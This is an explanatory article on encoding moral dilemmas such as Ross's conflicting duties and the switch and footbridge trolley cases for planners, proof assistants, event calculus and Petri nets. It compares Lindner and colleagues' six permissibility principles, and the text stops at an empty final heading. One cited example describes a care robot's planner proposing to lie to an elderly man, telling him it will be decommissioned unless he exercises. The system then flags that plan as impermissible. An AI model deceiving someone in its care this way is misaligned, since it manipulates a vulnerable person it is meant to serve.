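# Modelling moral dilemmas with automated planners and machine-checked proofs

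## Moral dilemmas, planners and proof checkers: the basic ideas

A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent has two or more obligations and can meet each one individually but not all of them together. Philosophers have discussed such situations since Plato. In this century, computer scientists have begun to write them in formal languages so that software can analyse them. Programs called planners search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and a second program can then test that sequence against the agent's obligations. Another kind of software checks whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises.

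### Conflicts of obligation

*W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2023) gives an everyday case. Someone, say Anna, has promised to meet a friend for lunch. As she sets out, her mother phones to say that she has had an accident and needs Anna to drive her to hospital. Anna can keep the promise or drive her mother, but not both. The case fits the definition, even though her mother's need outweighs the promise and hardly anyone would hesitate over the choice.

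Because so many conflicts are this easy, philosophers usually reserve the phrase "genuine dilemma" for a narrower set of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds the condition that neither obligation overrides the other. Anna's case doesn't meet this condition, but it is harder to say whether Jean-Paul Sartre's example does. In 1940 the Germans killed a student's brother, and the student wants to join the fight against them, but his mother lives with him and he is her one consolation. Some readers think his only difficulty is that he doesn't know the consequences. He ought to go if he knew he would make a difference to the war, and stay if he knew he would make none. On that reading one obligation does outweigh the other but he cannot tell which, so the encyclopedia would call the conflict "epistemic". Others think the two obligations weigh the same, and that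 no further facts would help him. His hesitation doesn't show which reading is right, because he would feel just as torn either way.

Anyone who encodes a moral conflict for a program has to decide whether it is a genuine dilemma or only hard to judge. More facts may resolve a conflict that is only hard to judge, but in a genuine dilemma the modeller has to decide which obligation comes first or admit that neither does.

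The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), introduced the standard term for obligations that can give way, prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as fulfilling a promise, that would make it the agent's actual duty if no other morally significant feature opposed it. Ross listed duties to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to see happiness distributed by merit, to help others, to improve oneself and not to injure anyone, but he did not claim the list was complete. He compared these duties to physical forces. Gravity towards one body tends to move an object in a certain direction, but its actual path depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, Anna's drive to the hospital tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress, and her actual duty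 depends on the whole act. An outweighed duty still matters, and Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel some compunction and make it up to the person they promised.

Ross also denied that there is any formula for weighing these duties, including adding up the good produced. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that helping a stranger would produce 1,001. Ross thought few people would find it self-evident that the promise should be broken, and that only a much larger gap would justify breaking it. He also didn't think that one kind of duty always overrides another. Promises normally come before benevolence, but a trivial promise gives way to a very great good. He thought the general duties are self-evident, but that a judgement about a particular act is only a considered opinion, rather like a judgement that a poem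 is beautiful on the whole. He wrote that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion". A program that returns a verdict has to contain such a principle, so its author must supply one even though Ross thought nobody had it.

### Do genuine dilemmas exist?

Ross, like Kant and Mill before him, assumed that a good moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas. Philosophers began to challenge this only in the last sixty years or so.

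One argument against genuine dilemmas is that they lead to a contradiction, given two principles that many people find obvious. The first is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has an obligation to do what they cannot do. The second, agglomeration, is that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows.

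1. The agent ought to do A, and ought to do B.
2. The agent cannot do both A and B.
3. By agglomeration, the agent ought to do both A and B.
4. Since "ought" implies "can", the agent can do both A and B.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, and lines 1 and 2 only describe a dilemma, so someone who keeps both principles must deny that the situation can arise. Defenders of dilemmas give up a principle instead. Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, and E. J. Lemmon took dilemmas to be counterexamples to "ought" implies "can". But a defender needs a reason to doubt the principle other than the existence of dilemmas, since that is what the two sides dispute.

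The best-known argument for genuine moral dilemmas starts from guilt. As Nair (2015) states it in *Moral dilemmas*, guilt is appropriate only if the agent ought to have acted otherwise. In some hard choices, guilt is appropriate whatever the agent does. In those cases, the agent ought to have acted otherwise whatever she did, so she faced a genuine dilemma.

Opponents reply that the feeling may be regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Guilt differs from regret partly because it involves believing that one has done wrong, so anyone who insists that Sartre's student should feel guilt, and not just regret, is assuming the point at issue. This reply seems to show that the argument from guilt is not enough by itself, but it leaves open whether there are dilemmas.

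Opponents have more trouble with cases in which a single duty requires two incompatible actions. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. Ranking kinds of duty cannot help her, because she has the same kind of duty to save each child. Opponents usually answer that her real obligation is to save one or the other, and that she meets it whichever she picks. That answer is easy to accept when two strangers are drowning at equal distances, but fewer people are comfortable with it here.

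### What a planner works with

Planners come from robotics and have no moral content of their own. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) explains them using the example of a person, a set of keys and a locked front door. A version with two actions is enough to show all the parts.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of three yes-or-no facts, which give eight possible states: whether the person is inside, whether she has the keys, and whether the door is locked. At the start, she is inside with the keys and the door is locked. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that she is outside and has the keys. An *action* changes one state into another. It has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Unlocking requires that she has the keys and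 the door is locked, and its effect is that the door is no longer locked. Leaving requires that she is inside and the door is unlocked, and its effect is that she is no longer inside.

In the starting state the door is locked, so the person cannot leave, but she can unlock it. Unlocking it produces a new state in which she can leave, and leaving reaches the goal. The *plan* is the sequence "unlock, leave".

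Most planners read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Helmert, in *An Introduction to PDDL*, describes the usual division into two files: one for the predicates and actions, and one for the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the second action might look like this:

```
(:action leave
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (inside) (not (locked)))
  :effect (not (inside)))
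```

Whether a plan works depends on those lines being right. In Aiello and Georgievski's formal version of the example, the only precondition for leaving is that the person is inside. This allows a plan in which she picks up the keys and walks out through the locked door. The slip is harmless in a set of lecture notes, but a planner has no information about doors, promises or injuries beyond what the description contains.

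Real problems have too many states to list, so a planner has to search selectively. In a delivery problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, there are 45 million ways to perform the single action of loading a container. Classical planning, the basic form of the method, also makes strong assumptions: the starting state is fully known, each action has one definite result, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and a plan either reaches the goal or does not.

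The last of these matters most for dilemmas. If Anna's goal is "be at lunch on time and have driven Mother to hospital", no plan exists and the planner can only report failure, which is correct but doesn't help Anna. The planning language's original manual, *PDDL*, dates from a 1998 planning competition and says the language is for expressing the "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions are possible and what they bring about. Somebody also has to specify which effects are harms, who caused them, and how much a promise weighs.

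### Provers, proof assistants and model finders

Three kinds of software work on arguments. A theorem prover takes premises and a conclusion and searches for a proof on its own. With a proof assistant, a person usually builds the proof, with whatever automatic help is available, and the software accepts it only if every step passes a small trusted checker. A model finder looks for a situation in which all the premises are true, or one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Theorem prover* uses "theorem prover" both for programs that handle a whole task themselves and for programs that work interactively with a person, as many authors do.

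A single package often combines a proof assistant with access to automated theorem provers and a model finder. Much of the work on ethics uses one such package, the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. In *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*, Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow describe two of its tools: Sledgehammer, which passes a problem to outside theorem provers, and Nitpick, a model finder that looks for counterexamples.

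Anna's lunch shows how theorem provers and model finders differ. Suppose the premises are that anyone who has made a promise ought to keep it unless somebody urgently needs help, and that Anna has promised to go to lunch. The conclusion to test is that she ought to go. A theorem prover will find no proof because none exists, but the user can learn little from this failure alone, since the program might have stopped too soon. A model finder can settle the question by producing a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false: Anna has promised to go, her mother is hurt and urgently needs help, and Anna has no obligation to go to lunch. If the user adds the premise that nobody urgently needs help, the conclusion can be proved in a couple of steps.

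An argument is valid when there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. An argument can be valid without being sound. For example, a proof assistant would accept "Everyone ought to keep every promise, whatever else happens; Anna promised to go to lunch; so Anna ought to go to lunch" as valid, but Ross would reject the first premise. Proof assistants can establish validity, and model finders can show that a set of premises is consistent, meaning that they all hold in some possible situation, but neither result shows that the premises are true.

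### Three questions and where they came from

Researchers have tried to use these tools to determine which plans a given ethical principle permits, which obligation gives way when an agent cannot meet them all, and whether a moral conclusion, or a whole ethical theory, follows from its stated premises. A common test for the first question is the trolley cases, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person.

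A single system may have to handle more than one of these. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes an arrangement in which a planner suggests an action and a separate ethical reasoner checks it against written rules before the machine carries it out.

Planning is the older part of the subject. The planner STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built in 1971 for a wheeled robot named Shakey, gave the field its way of describing actions. Much later, at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed governing robots by proof. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), from the same symposium, suggested that a machine could use a consistency test modelled on Kant to sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory.

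A year later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) generalised the proposal. A robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic (a logic with operators for obligation and permission) that humans have chosen. If it cannot reach a verdict, it should stop and consult them. Bringsjord and his colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave later.

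Their example is a hospital with two robots on night duty. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. The other could delay a second patient's expensive pain medication to save money. The researchers wrote four candidate ethical codes and labelled the four possible outcomes from best to worst. They then tested whether each code provably leads to the best outcome, in which both patients get proper care. Only the code that forbids both misdeeds does. The proof assumes that the robots carry out their most stringent obligations, so it does not cover a robot that malfunctions. The harshest code, a severe form of utilitarianism, just as validly implies that the first robot ought to switch off the life support. The choice between the codes depends on how the researchers labelled the outcomes, which they did before any proof began.

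Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They had not yet worked out what a robot should do after a human colleague has failed in an obligation, proofs in expressive logics can be slow to find, and the method can be used only where people can state an ethical code in plain language. By 2021 the group had its own theorem prover, ShadowProver, and a planner built from automated reasoning, Spectra. Both appear in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021).

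## Encoding a dilemma as a planning problem

A planner needs a starting state, a list of actions and a goal, which someone has to extract from a story. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) set out a way to do this for moral cases and tried it on two versions of the trolley problem.

### States, events and values

A planning task in their formalism has four parts, written ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. V is the set of variables. Each variable takes one value from a finite list, so a trolley can be at the start, on the left track or on the right track, whereas every fact in the locked-door example was either true or false. A *fact* pairs a variable with a value, and a *state* gives every variable a value. The starting state is s₀ and the goal is s⋆.

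A is the set of actions, whose effects can have their own conditions. For example, pulling a lever is a single action with two conditional effects, one that moves the lever left if it is on the right and one that moves it right if it is on the left. A always includes the *empty action*, which has no precondition and no effects, so the agent can choose to do nothing at any step.

Classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts, so a runaway trolley would stand still. Lindner and colleagues therefore add timed events, each of which happens on its own at listed time points. At every step, the agent's action takes effect first, followed by any event due at that time. If the agent stops acting before the last event, empty actions fill the remaining steps.

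Morality comes in through a function u, which assigns a number to every fact and to every action of the agent. A negative number means morally bad, zero means indifferent and a positive number means good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts:

u(s) = the sum of u(f) over every fact f that holds in s

The value of a plan is the value of its final state. It does not include the values of actions, because on some moral views an action is right or wrong in itself, regardless of its effects. The modeller may even classify an action as neutral when all its effects are bad.

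The formalism has no symbol for obligation, so someone who thinks a bystander ought to save five people and ought not to kill one has to express both through the goal and the numerical values.

### The switch case

The trolley problem goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, the bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where the one person is. The encoding by Lindner and colleagues looks like this in plain notation, with "man" for the one person and "men" for the five:

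```
variables  man:   alive, dead
           men:   alive, dead
           tram:  start, left, right
           lever: left, right

start      man=alive, men=alive, tram=start, lever=right
goal       men=alive

action     pull:
             if lever=right then lever:=left
             if lever=left  then lever:=right

event      advance, at times 1 and 2:
             if tram=start and lever=right then tram:=right
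             if tram=start and lever=left  then tram:=left
             if tram=right then men:=dead
             if tram=left  then man:=dead

values     man=alive  1     man=dead  -1
           men=alive  5     men=dead  -5
           pull, and every fact about tram or lever:  0
```

The four conditions in "advance" refer to the state just before the event. At time 1 the tram is still at the start, so it only moves onto a track, and the death follows at time 2.

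| | Bystander pulls at the start | Bystander does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | lever moves to the left | lever stays on the right |
| Time 1 | tram on the left track, everyone alive | tram on the right track, everyone alive |
| Time 2 | man dead, men alive | man alive, men dead |
| Value | −1 + 5 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

The starting state is worth 6 because everyone is alive, but no sequence of actions can save them all. Pulling the lever after time 1 still moves it but doesn't help, because the tram is already on the right-hand track.

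### The footbridge case

In the other version, a big man is standing on a footbridge over the track. The only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley, and doing so will kill him.

```
variables  man:  onBridge, deadOnTrack
           men:  alive, dead

start      man=onBridge, men=alive
goal       men=alive

action     push (possible only if man=onBridge):
             man:=deadOnTrack

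event      advance, at time 1:
             if man=onBridge then men:=dead

values     man=onBridge  1     man=deadOnTrack  -1
           men=alive     5     men=dead         -5
           push         -1
```

If the agent pushes the man, he is dead on the track by the time the trolley advances, so the condition for killing the five is false and they live. The total is −1 + 5 = 4. If she does nothing, the man stays on the bridge and the five die, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4.

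So the sums are the same as in the switch case. Most people who answer surveys about these cases accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man, and the value of the final state cannot explain why. The encodings differ in two other ways. First, Lindner and colleagues give pushing a value of −1 and pulling a value of 0. The −1 does not affect the totals, and even if it did, pushing would score 3 and still be far ahead. It matters only to principles that judge actions in themselves. Second, the fate of the five depends directly on what has happened to the man in the footbridge case, but only on where the tram is in the switch case.

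### What the modeller decides

The switch case can also be encoded in other ways. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses just three yes-or-no facts: "five will die", "one will die" and "done". It leaves out the lever, the track and the clock. "Five will die" is true at the start. The agent can pull, which makes "five will die" false and "one will die" true, or she can refrain. Both actions make "done" true, and "done" is the only goal. The totals are again 4 and −4.

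The change of goal matters because it determines whether doing nothing counts as a plan. In the 2019 formalism, a plan has to end in a state where the goal holds, and the goal is that the five are alive. Strictly, then, doing nothing isn't a plan for that task, although Lindner and colleagues go on to judge it as "the empty plan". A planner would only propose pulling the lever. With the neutral goal "done", pulling and refraining are both plans, and the choice between them depends on the ethical principle.

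Refraining is also an action with its own list of effects, which contains only "done" in the published encoding. If the modeller adds "five will die" to the list, no state changes, because the fact was already true, and the sums stay at 4 and −4. But Krarup and colleagues count a plan as causing a fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan has it as an effect. Under this definition, a bystander who stands still causes five deaths only if the list includes the extra effect, so a principle that forbids causing harm would judge her differently in the two models.

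The modeller has just as much freedom in choosing the numbers. Lindner and colleagues give survival a positive value and death a negative one. If only deaths counted, pulling the lever would be worth −1 and doing nothing −5. Pulling would still be better, but it would fail their version of double effect, which requires an action to be good on balance.

A modeller can also add facts that have nothing to do with who lives. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) add to the footbridge case the fact that the agent has not become a murderer. If the numerical model gives this fact a value of w when it is true and −w when it is false, pushing scores 4 − w and doing nothing scores −4 + w, so doing nothing scores higher when w is greater than 4. Bonnemains and colleagues use preferences instead of numbers, and they find that the result depends on how one compares sets of good facts.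 Pushing is still preferred if the five survivors need to outweigh only one item on the other side, but not if they must outweigh every item.

Lindner and colleagues judge whole plans by their final states because a plan may have to make things worse for a while in order to make them much better later, and a test applied to each step would forbid such a plan. As a result, a harm that heals before the end doesn't affect the plan's score. A plan in which a robot breaks someone's arm and then gets it mended can score as well as one in which nobody is hurt. To count such harms, a modeller can add harm facts, which become true when the harm happens and stay true for good. The formalism doesn't supply these facts, so a modeller who forgets them leaves temporary injuries out of the evaluation.

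A last example shows how much the choice of variables can matter. In the footbridge encoding, "man" has only two values, on the bridge and dead on the track, so he cannot be on the track and alive. Suppose the modeller splits this variable in two, one for where the man is and one for whether he is alive. Pushing now changes only his position. When the trolley advances, it kills him if he is on the track and kills the five if he is on the bridge. The totals are still 4 and −4. But in the original encoding his death keeps the five alive, while in the new one his position keeps them alive and his death is a further result. A principle that forbids using a death as a means would rule out pushing in the original encoding but not in the new one, provided position has no moral value. It isn't obvious which version is more faithful to the story. The trolley stops because a heavy body is in its way,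 and would stop even if the man somehow survived.

### Event calculus and Petri nets

Researchers have also written the trolley cases in formalisms from outside planning. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses the event calculus, a logical framework from the 1980s for describing what events make true and false over time. It implements the event calculus in answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules and a solver returns every set of statements that satisfies them.

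Their model puts both cases into one scene. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and another is on the bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the person on the bridge. The train running on to the next section and the train crashing into whoever is there are both automatic events. They happen whenever their preconditions hold, so the modeller doesn't have to work out in advance when the train will arrive. If the agent pushes the person onto section 2, the train runs twice and crashes at time 2.

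The solver's output includes a record of what caused or prevented what. It lists the crash into the five as prevented by the switch in the switch case, and by the crash into the onlooker in the push case. The causal rules therefore distinguish harm as a side effect from harm as a means, without anyone having to label each case. The model represents the onlooker's position separately from his being alive, as in the split encoding, but still classifies the harm as a means because Berreby and colleagues trace links between events, and a single event, the crash, both kills the man and stops the train.

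The French ETHICAA project used Petri nets, which are diagrams made of places and transitions. A token in a place shows that a condition holds, and a transition represents an event that takes tokens from some places and puts them in others. In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) represent each moral value as a place that starts with a token, and an event that betrays the value removes the token. Their trolley models have two values, "Thou shalt not kill" and "Minimize casualties".

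In the footbridge net, pushing uses up "Thou shalt not kill". If the agent does nothing, the trolley reaches the end of its section, which uses up "Minimize casualties". The agent loses one value either way, which is close to the definition of a dilemma. In the switch net, the researchers drew no arrow between "Thou shalt not kill" and the switch, because they held that moving a switch is not in itself an act of killing. Without that arrow, throwing the switch violates neither value, and the case is no longer a dilemma. The researchers point out that a modeller who traced the consequences of the switch would add the arrow.

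Petri nets are good for showing several things happening at once and recording which agent betrayed which value. The ETHICAA researchers use them for a case in which a human operator and an automated system disagree about where a failing drone should crash. Their nets don't weigh one value against another. The planning formalism makes such comparisons easy, and an ordinary planner can use it to search for courses of action that the modeller hasn't listed. The event calculus model is the most convenient of the three for questions about causes.

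### Does the encoding already contain the verdict?

An obvious objection to this approach is that the modeller has answered the moral question before the program starts. Berreby and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier encoding by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. In that program, the rule for the switch case labels the death "niKill", for unintentional killing, and the rule for the footbridge case labels it "iKill". A further rule excludes intentional killing. The program therefore permits the switch and forbids the push, but only because Pereira and Saptawijaya had already labelled which killing was intentional. This can't be derived from the other rules, so each new case needs new labels.

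Berreby and colleagues instead wanted to describe the world without ethics and put the moral rules in a separate layer. Their causal rules largely achieve this, since the same rules cover both cases, but the modeller still has to make judgements. An event in their model is undesirable only if it directly violates a right, such as the right to stay alive. Pushing the man directly changes only where he is, so it counts as neutral. Lindner and colleagues give the same push a value of −1, and Bonnemains and colleagues classify it as bad.

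Language models now write some encodings. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model drafts ethical rules and turns them into planning code, and users review both. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract dilemmas from a text and write them as constraints for a solver. Its instructions say that the two duties "SHOULD be mutually exclusive when possible", and suggest asserting a statement for one duty and its negation for the other where the values logically conflict. For Anna in the lunch example, that could produce "go to lunch" and "do not go to lunch". Her difficulty is that she can't be in two places at once, and a brother with a car would solve it. But no change in the facts could make a statement and its negation both true, so the encoding would make her conflict look much deeper than it is.

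The usual reply is that everyone who judges a moral case makes assumptions like these, and that a formal encoding at least makes them explicit. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that the choice of facts, the values, the preferences and the range of consequences all depend on the designer, but they argue that formalisation "enables subjectivity to be identified and located more precisely". Someone who thinks pushing is no worse in itself than pulling can find the −1, change it to 0 and see what follows. A formal encoding can also expose mistakes. In the output that Berreby and colleagues print for the switch case, the train takes the switch and runs along the main track in the same step, so it is briefly on both tracks.

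This reply works well for assumptions that are written down, but less well for what the modeller left out. The −1 appears on its own line, but nothing in the footbridge encoding indicates that the man's position and his death could have been separate facts. A reader has to think of that alternative before she can see that Lindner and colleagues made a choice.

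## Testing a plan against an ethical principle

Once someone has encoded a dilemma, a program can take the planning task, the moral values, a plan and an ethical principle, and output "permissible" or "impermissible". Lindner and colleagues define six principles for this purpose. They presented five at a workshop in 2018 and added the sixth, which comes from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in 2019. *Felix Lindner Publications* also lists a 2020 journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*.

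In the definitions, a plan π is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that ends in the state sₙ. Any other sequence π′ ends in the state final(π′). "f ∈ s" means that the fact f holds in the state s. A fact or an action is *bad* if its value u is below zero.

### Actions and outcomes

Under the **deontological principle**, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself:

u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ in π

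The program looks up the value of each action and ignores everything that happens afterwards. Pulling the lever has a value of 0, so it passes, and pushing the man has a value of −1, so it fails.

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) shows how a system can explain such a verdict to a user. In its example, a robot's goal is to get Frank, the elderly man it looks after, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie and tell him that it will be decommissioned unless he gets healthy. The modeller has marked lying as bad and begging as neutral. If the planner proposes the lie, a user can suggest begging instead. The system then has the planner produce a plan that includes begging, tests both plans, and reports that the original is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas begging him is not. It can't explain why lying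 is bad, because the modeller supplied that judgement as an input.

Under the **utilitarian principle**, a plan is permissible if it ends in a state at least as good as any other the agent could have reached:

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′

In both trolley cases, acting in time leads to a total of 4 and doing nothing to −4. Pulling and pushing therefore pass, and doing nothing fails.

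### Whether the plan caused the harm

The **do-no-harm principle** forbids plans that cause harm, so the program needs a way to test whether an action causes harm. Lindner and colleagues use a counterfactual test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

1. Run the plan and list the bad facts in the final state.
2. Pick some of the plan's actions, replace them with empty actions, and run the plan again.
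3. If a bad fact on the list no longer holds at the end, the plan is impermissible.
4. Otherwise try another selection. The plan passes if no selection removes any of the bad facts.

In symbols:

f ∈ final(π′) for every bad fact f ∈ sₙ and every π′ that replaces some of the actions in π with empty ones

Step 2 needs a special rule because removing an action can make a later one impossible. If the person behind the locked door drops "unlock" from the plan "unlock, leave", she can't leave. Normally the remaining sequence would not be executable, so there would be no final state to inspect. For these tests, the program skips any action that has become impossible and continues with the rest.

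Pulling the lever fails because the only bad fact at the end is the man's death, and without the pull he lives. Pushing fails for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes, since there is no action to leave out. The test also ignores what else would have happened without the action. A vaccination that saves a child's life but leaves her with a sore arm fails if the modeller lists the sore arm as bad.

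The test tries every selection of actions because removing them one at a time can miss a harm. If a cook poisons both the soup and the wine, and either would kill the diner, the diner still dies when only one poisoning is removed. Removing the whole plan can also give the wrong answer. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan that first heals a harm and then brings it back. The harm would have been there without the plan, so the agent seems to have made nothing worse. But the plan fails because the harm would be gone if she had stopped after the healing.

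The test works less well for harms that someone or something else would have caused anyway. The program can remove the agent's actions but not outside events such as the trolley. A bystander who shoots a man just before the trolley would hit him therefore passes do-no-harm, because the man ends up dead with or without the shot.

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives a more realistic case, in which two factories discharge waste into a lake that supplies a village. One makes internet-connected speakers, and the other makes life-saving medicines. Either discharge is enough to make the water untreatable. If both factories start production, the village would have lost its water even if one had stayed shut, so a test that removes one factory's actions at a time finds that neither is a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues instead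 use the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Under this test, both factories are causes if they start together, but only the speaker factory is a cause if it starts first.

Sarmiento and colleagues also criticise programs that compare the world before and after a plan and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots someone on the side track before the trolley arrives, such a program attributes the death to the bystander who pulled the lever. The do-no-harm test avoids this mistake because the victim would still be dead if nobody had pulled the lever.

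Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The **Asimovian principle** therefore compares the plan with everything the agent could have done, and not only with reduced versions of itself:

f ∈ final(π′) for every bad fact f ∈ sₙ and every sequence of actions π′ open to the agent

Any plan that passes this test also passes do-no-harm, because reduced versions of the plan are among the things the agent could have done, but a plan can pass do-no-harm and still fail this test.

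In the trolley cases, a robot that follows the Asimovian principle has no permissible option, not even doing nothing. Pulling the lever is forbidden because doing nothing would have spared the one man, and doing nothing is forbidden because pulling the lever would have spared the five. The same is true in the footbridge case. This happens because each death is avoidable, and the principle treats each one separately without ranking the two harms.

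### Whether the harm was a means

The **do-no-instrumental-harm principle** is more lenient. It allows harm as a side effect and forbids it only as a means to the agent's goal. To tell the two apart, the program leaves the actions in place and deletes one of their effects. A fact m is a means to a goal fact e if:

e ∈ sₙ, and e ∉ final(π′) for some π′ that deletes the effect m from one or more of the actions in π

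A plan is permissible if no bad fact in its final state is a means to any part of the goal.

In the footbridge case, the program deletes "the man is dead on the track" from the effects of pushing. Pushing then has no effect, so the man is still on the bridge when the trolley advances, and the five die. His death is therefore a means to saving them. In the switch case, deleting the man's death makes no difference to the five because the trolley is on the other track anyway, so his death is a side effect.

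Lindner and colleagues wanted a counterfactual test because an earlier definition, by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, could count one guest's wish for tea as a means to serving another guest. Before settling on their final definition, they tried deleting the effect from a single action, but found a case where that fails. Someone switches on a lamp and lights a candle to see an object in a dark room. The light is obviously a means to seeing the object, but the test misses this because she can still see by one source when the other's light is deleted.

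Deleting the effect everywhere solves that case but fails in another. Suppose pressing a button toggles a light. The light starts on, the goal is for it to be on at the end, and the plan is to press the button twice.

| Effect deleted from | Lamp and candle: can she see the object? | Two presses: is the light on at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| neither action | yes | yes |
| the first action only | yes | no |
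| the second action only | yes | no |
| both actions | no | yes |

The final definition counts a fact as a means if any pattern of deletions defeats the goal, so it counts the fact as a means in both cases. This is clearly right for the lamp and candle, but less clearly so for the button. Someone who presses the button twice only gets back to where she started, and it seems odd to call her pressing a means to having the light on.

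A similar oddity explains a result that surprised Lindner and colleagues. They found a plan that passes a ban on all harm but fails a ban on harm as a means, although one would expect the first ban to be stricter. The plan's only action makes two facts true, p and the harm h. An event that follows achieves the goal if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true in any case.

- With the full plan, p and h are both true. The goal holds at the end, and so does the harm.
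- Without the action, p and h are both false when the event occurs. The goal still holds, and the event still brings about the harm. The agent therefore didn't cause it, and the plan passes do-no-harm.
- With only h deleted from the action, p is true and h is false, so the goal fails. The harm counts as a means, and the plan fails do-no-instrumental-harm.

The agent in this example is using a harm that was going to happen anyway, and which she didn't need.

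The definition also has a loophole. In Lindner and colleagues' 2019 wording, the program deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, but in many plans an event causes the harm. Suppose a nephew poisons his uncle's tea. At time 1 the uncle drinks it and dies, and at time 2 the nephew inherits because his uncle is dead. The death is an effect of the event at time 1, so deleting it from the nephew's action changes nothing, and on a literal reading the death isn't a means to the inheritance. The single-deletion version from 2018 also covered the effects of events, and allowing such deletions again would close the loophole.

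### Double effect and the verdicts

The **principle of double effect** combines several of these tests. A plan is permissible if all five conditions hold:

1. It passes the deontological test, so u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action.
2. At least one goal fact is good, with u above 0.
3. No goal fact is bad.
4. It passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test.
5. Its final state is good on balance, so u(sₙ) > 0.

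Conditions 2 and 3 concern the agent's intentions, which this formalism equates with her goals. The table gives the verdicts on the trolley cases as Lindner and colleagues encode them.

| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man | Doing nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible: the action has value 0 | Impermissible: the action has value −1 | Permissible: the empty action is neutral |
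| Utilitarian | Permissible: 4 is the best total available | Permissible: 4 is the best total available | Impermissible: −4, when 4 was available |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible: without the pull the man lives | Impermissible: without the push the man lives | Permissible: there is no action to remove |
| Asimovian | Impermissible: doing nothing would spare the man | Impermissible: doing nothing would spare the man | Impermissible: acting would spare the five |
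| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible: the five live even with the man's death deleted | Impermissible: the five die with the man's death deleted | Permissible: the goal fails, so nothing is a means to it |
| Double effect | Permissible: all five conditions hold | Impermissible: conditions 1 and 4 fail | Impermissible: the total is −4, so condition 5 fails |

The principle of double effect rules out pushing the man both because pushing is bad in itself and because his death is a means to saving the five. Either reason would be enough, so disputing the −1 for pushing would not by itself make it permissible. The principle also matches the usual survey answers.

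Lindner and colleagues judge doing nothing only by the utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian principles, but the other entries in that column follow from the definitions. According to the last entry, double effect rules out both pushing the man off the footbridge and leaving him alone. Hardly any defender of the doctrine would accept this, because they use it to decide when someone may cause harm, not to condemn people who refuse to cause it.

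Condition 5 causes the trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional versions of the doctrine, and both require the good effect to be important enough to justify the bad one. Condition 5 instead adds up the value of everything that is true at the end, whether or not the agent had anything to do with it. If the modeller adds six living people in the next town, each worth 1, doing nothing on the footbridge scores 2 and becomes permissible.

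One traditional version also requires an agent to get the good effect without the bad one if she can. The formal version has no such condition. If the bystander also had a brake that would save all six people, the formal version would still permit her to pull the lever and kill one of them.

### How much work the tests take

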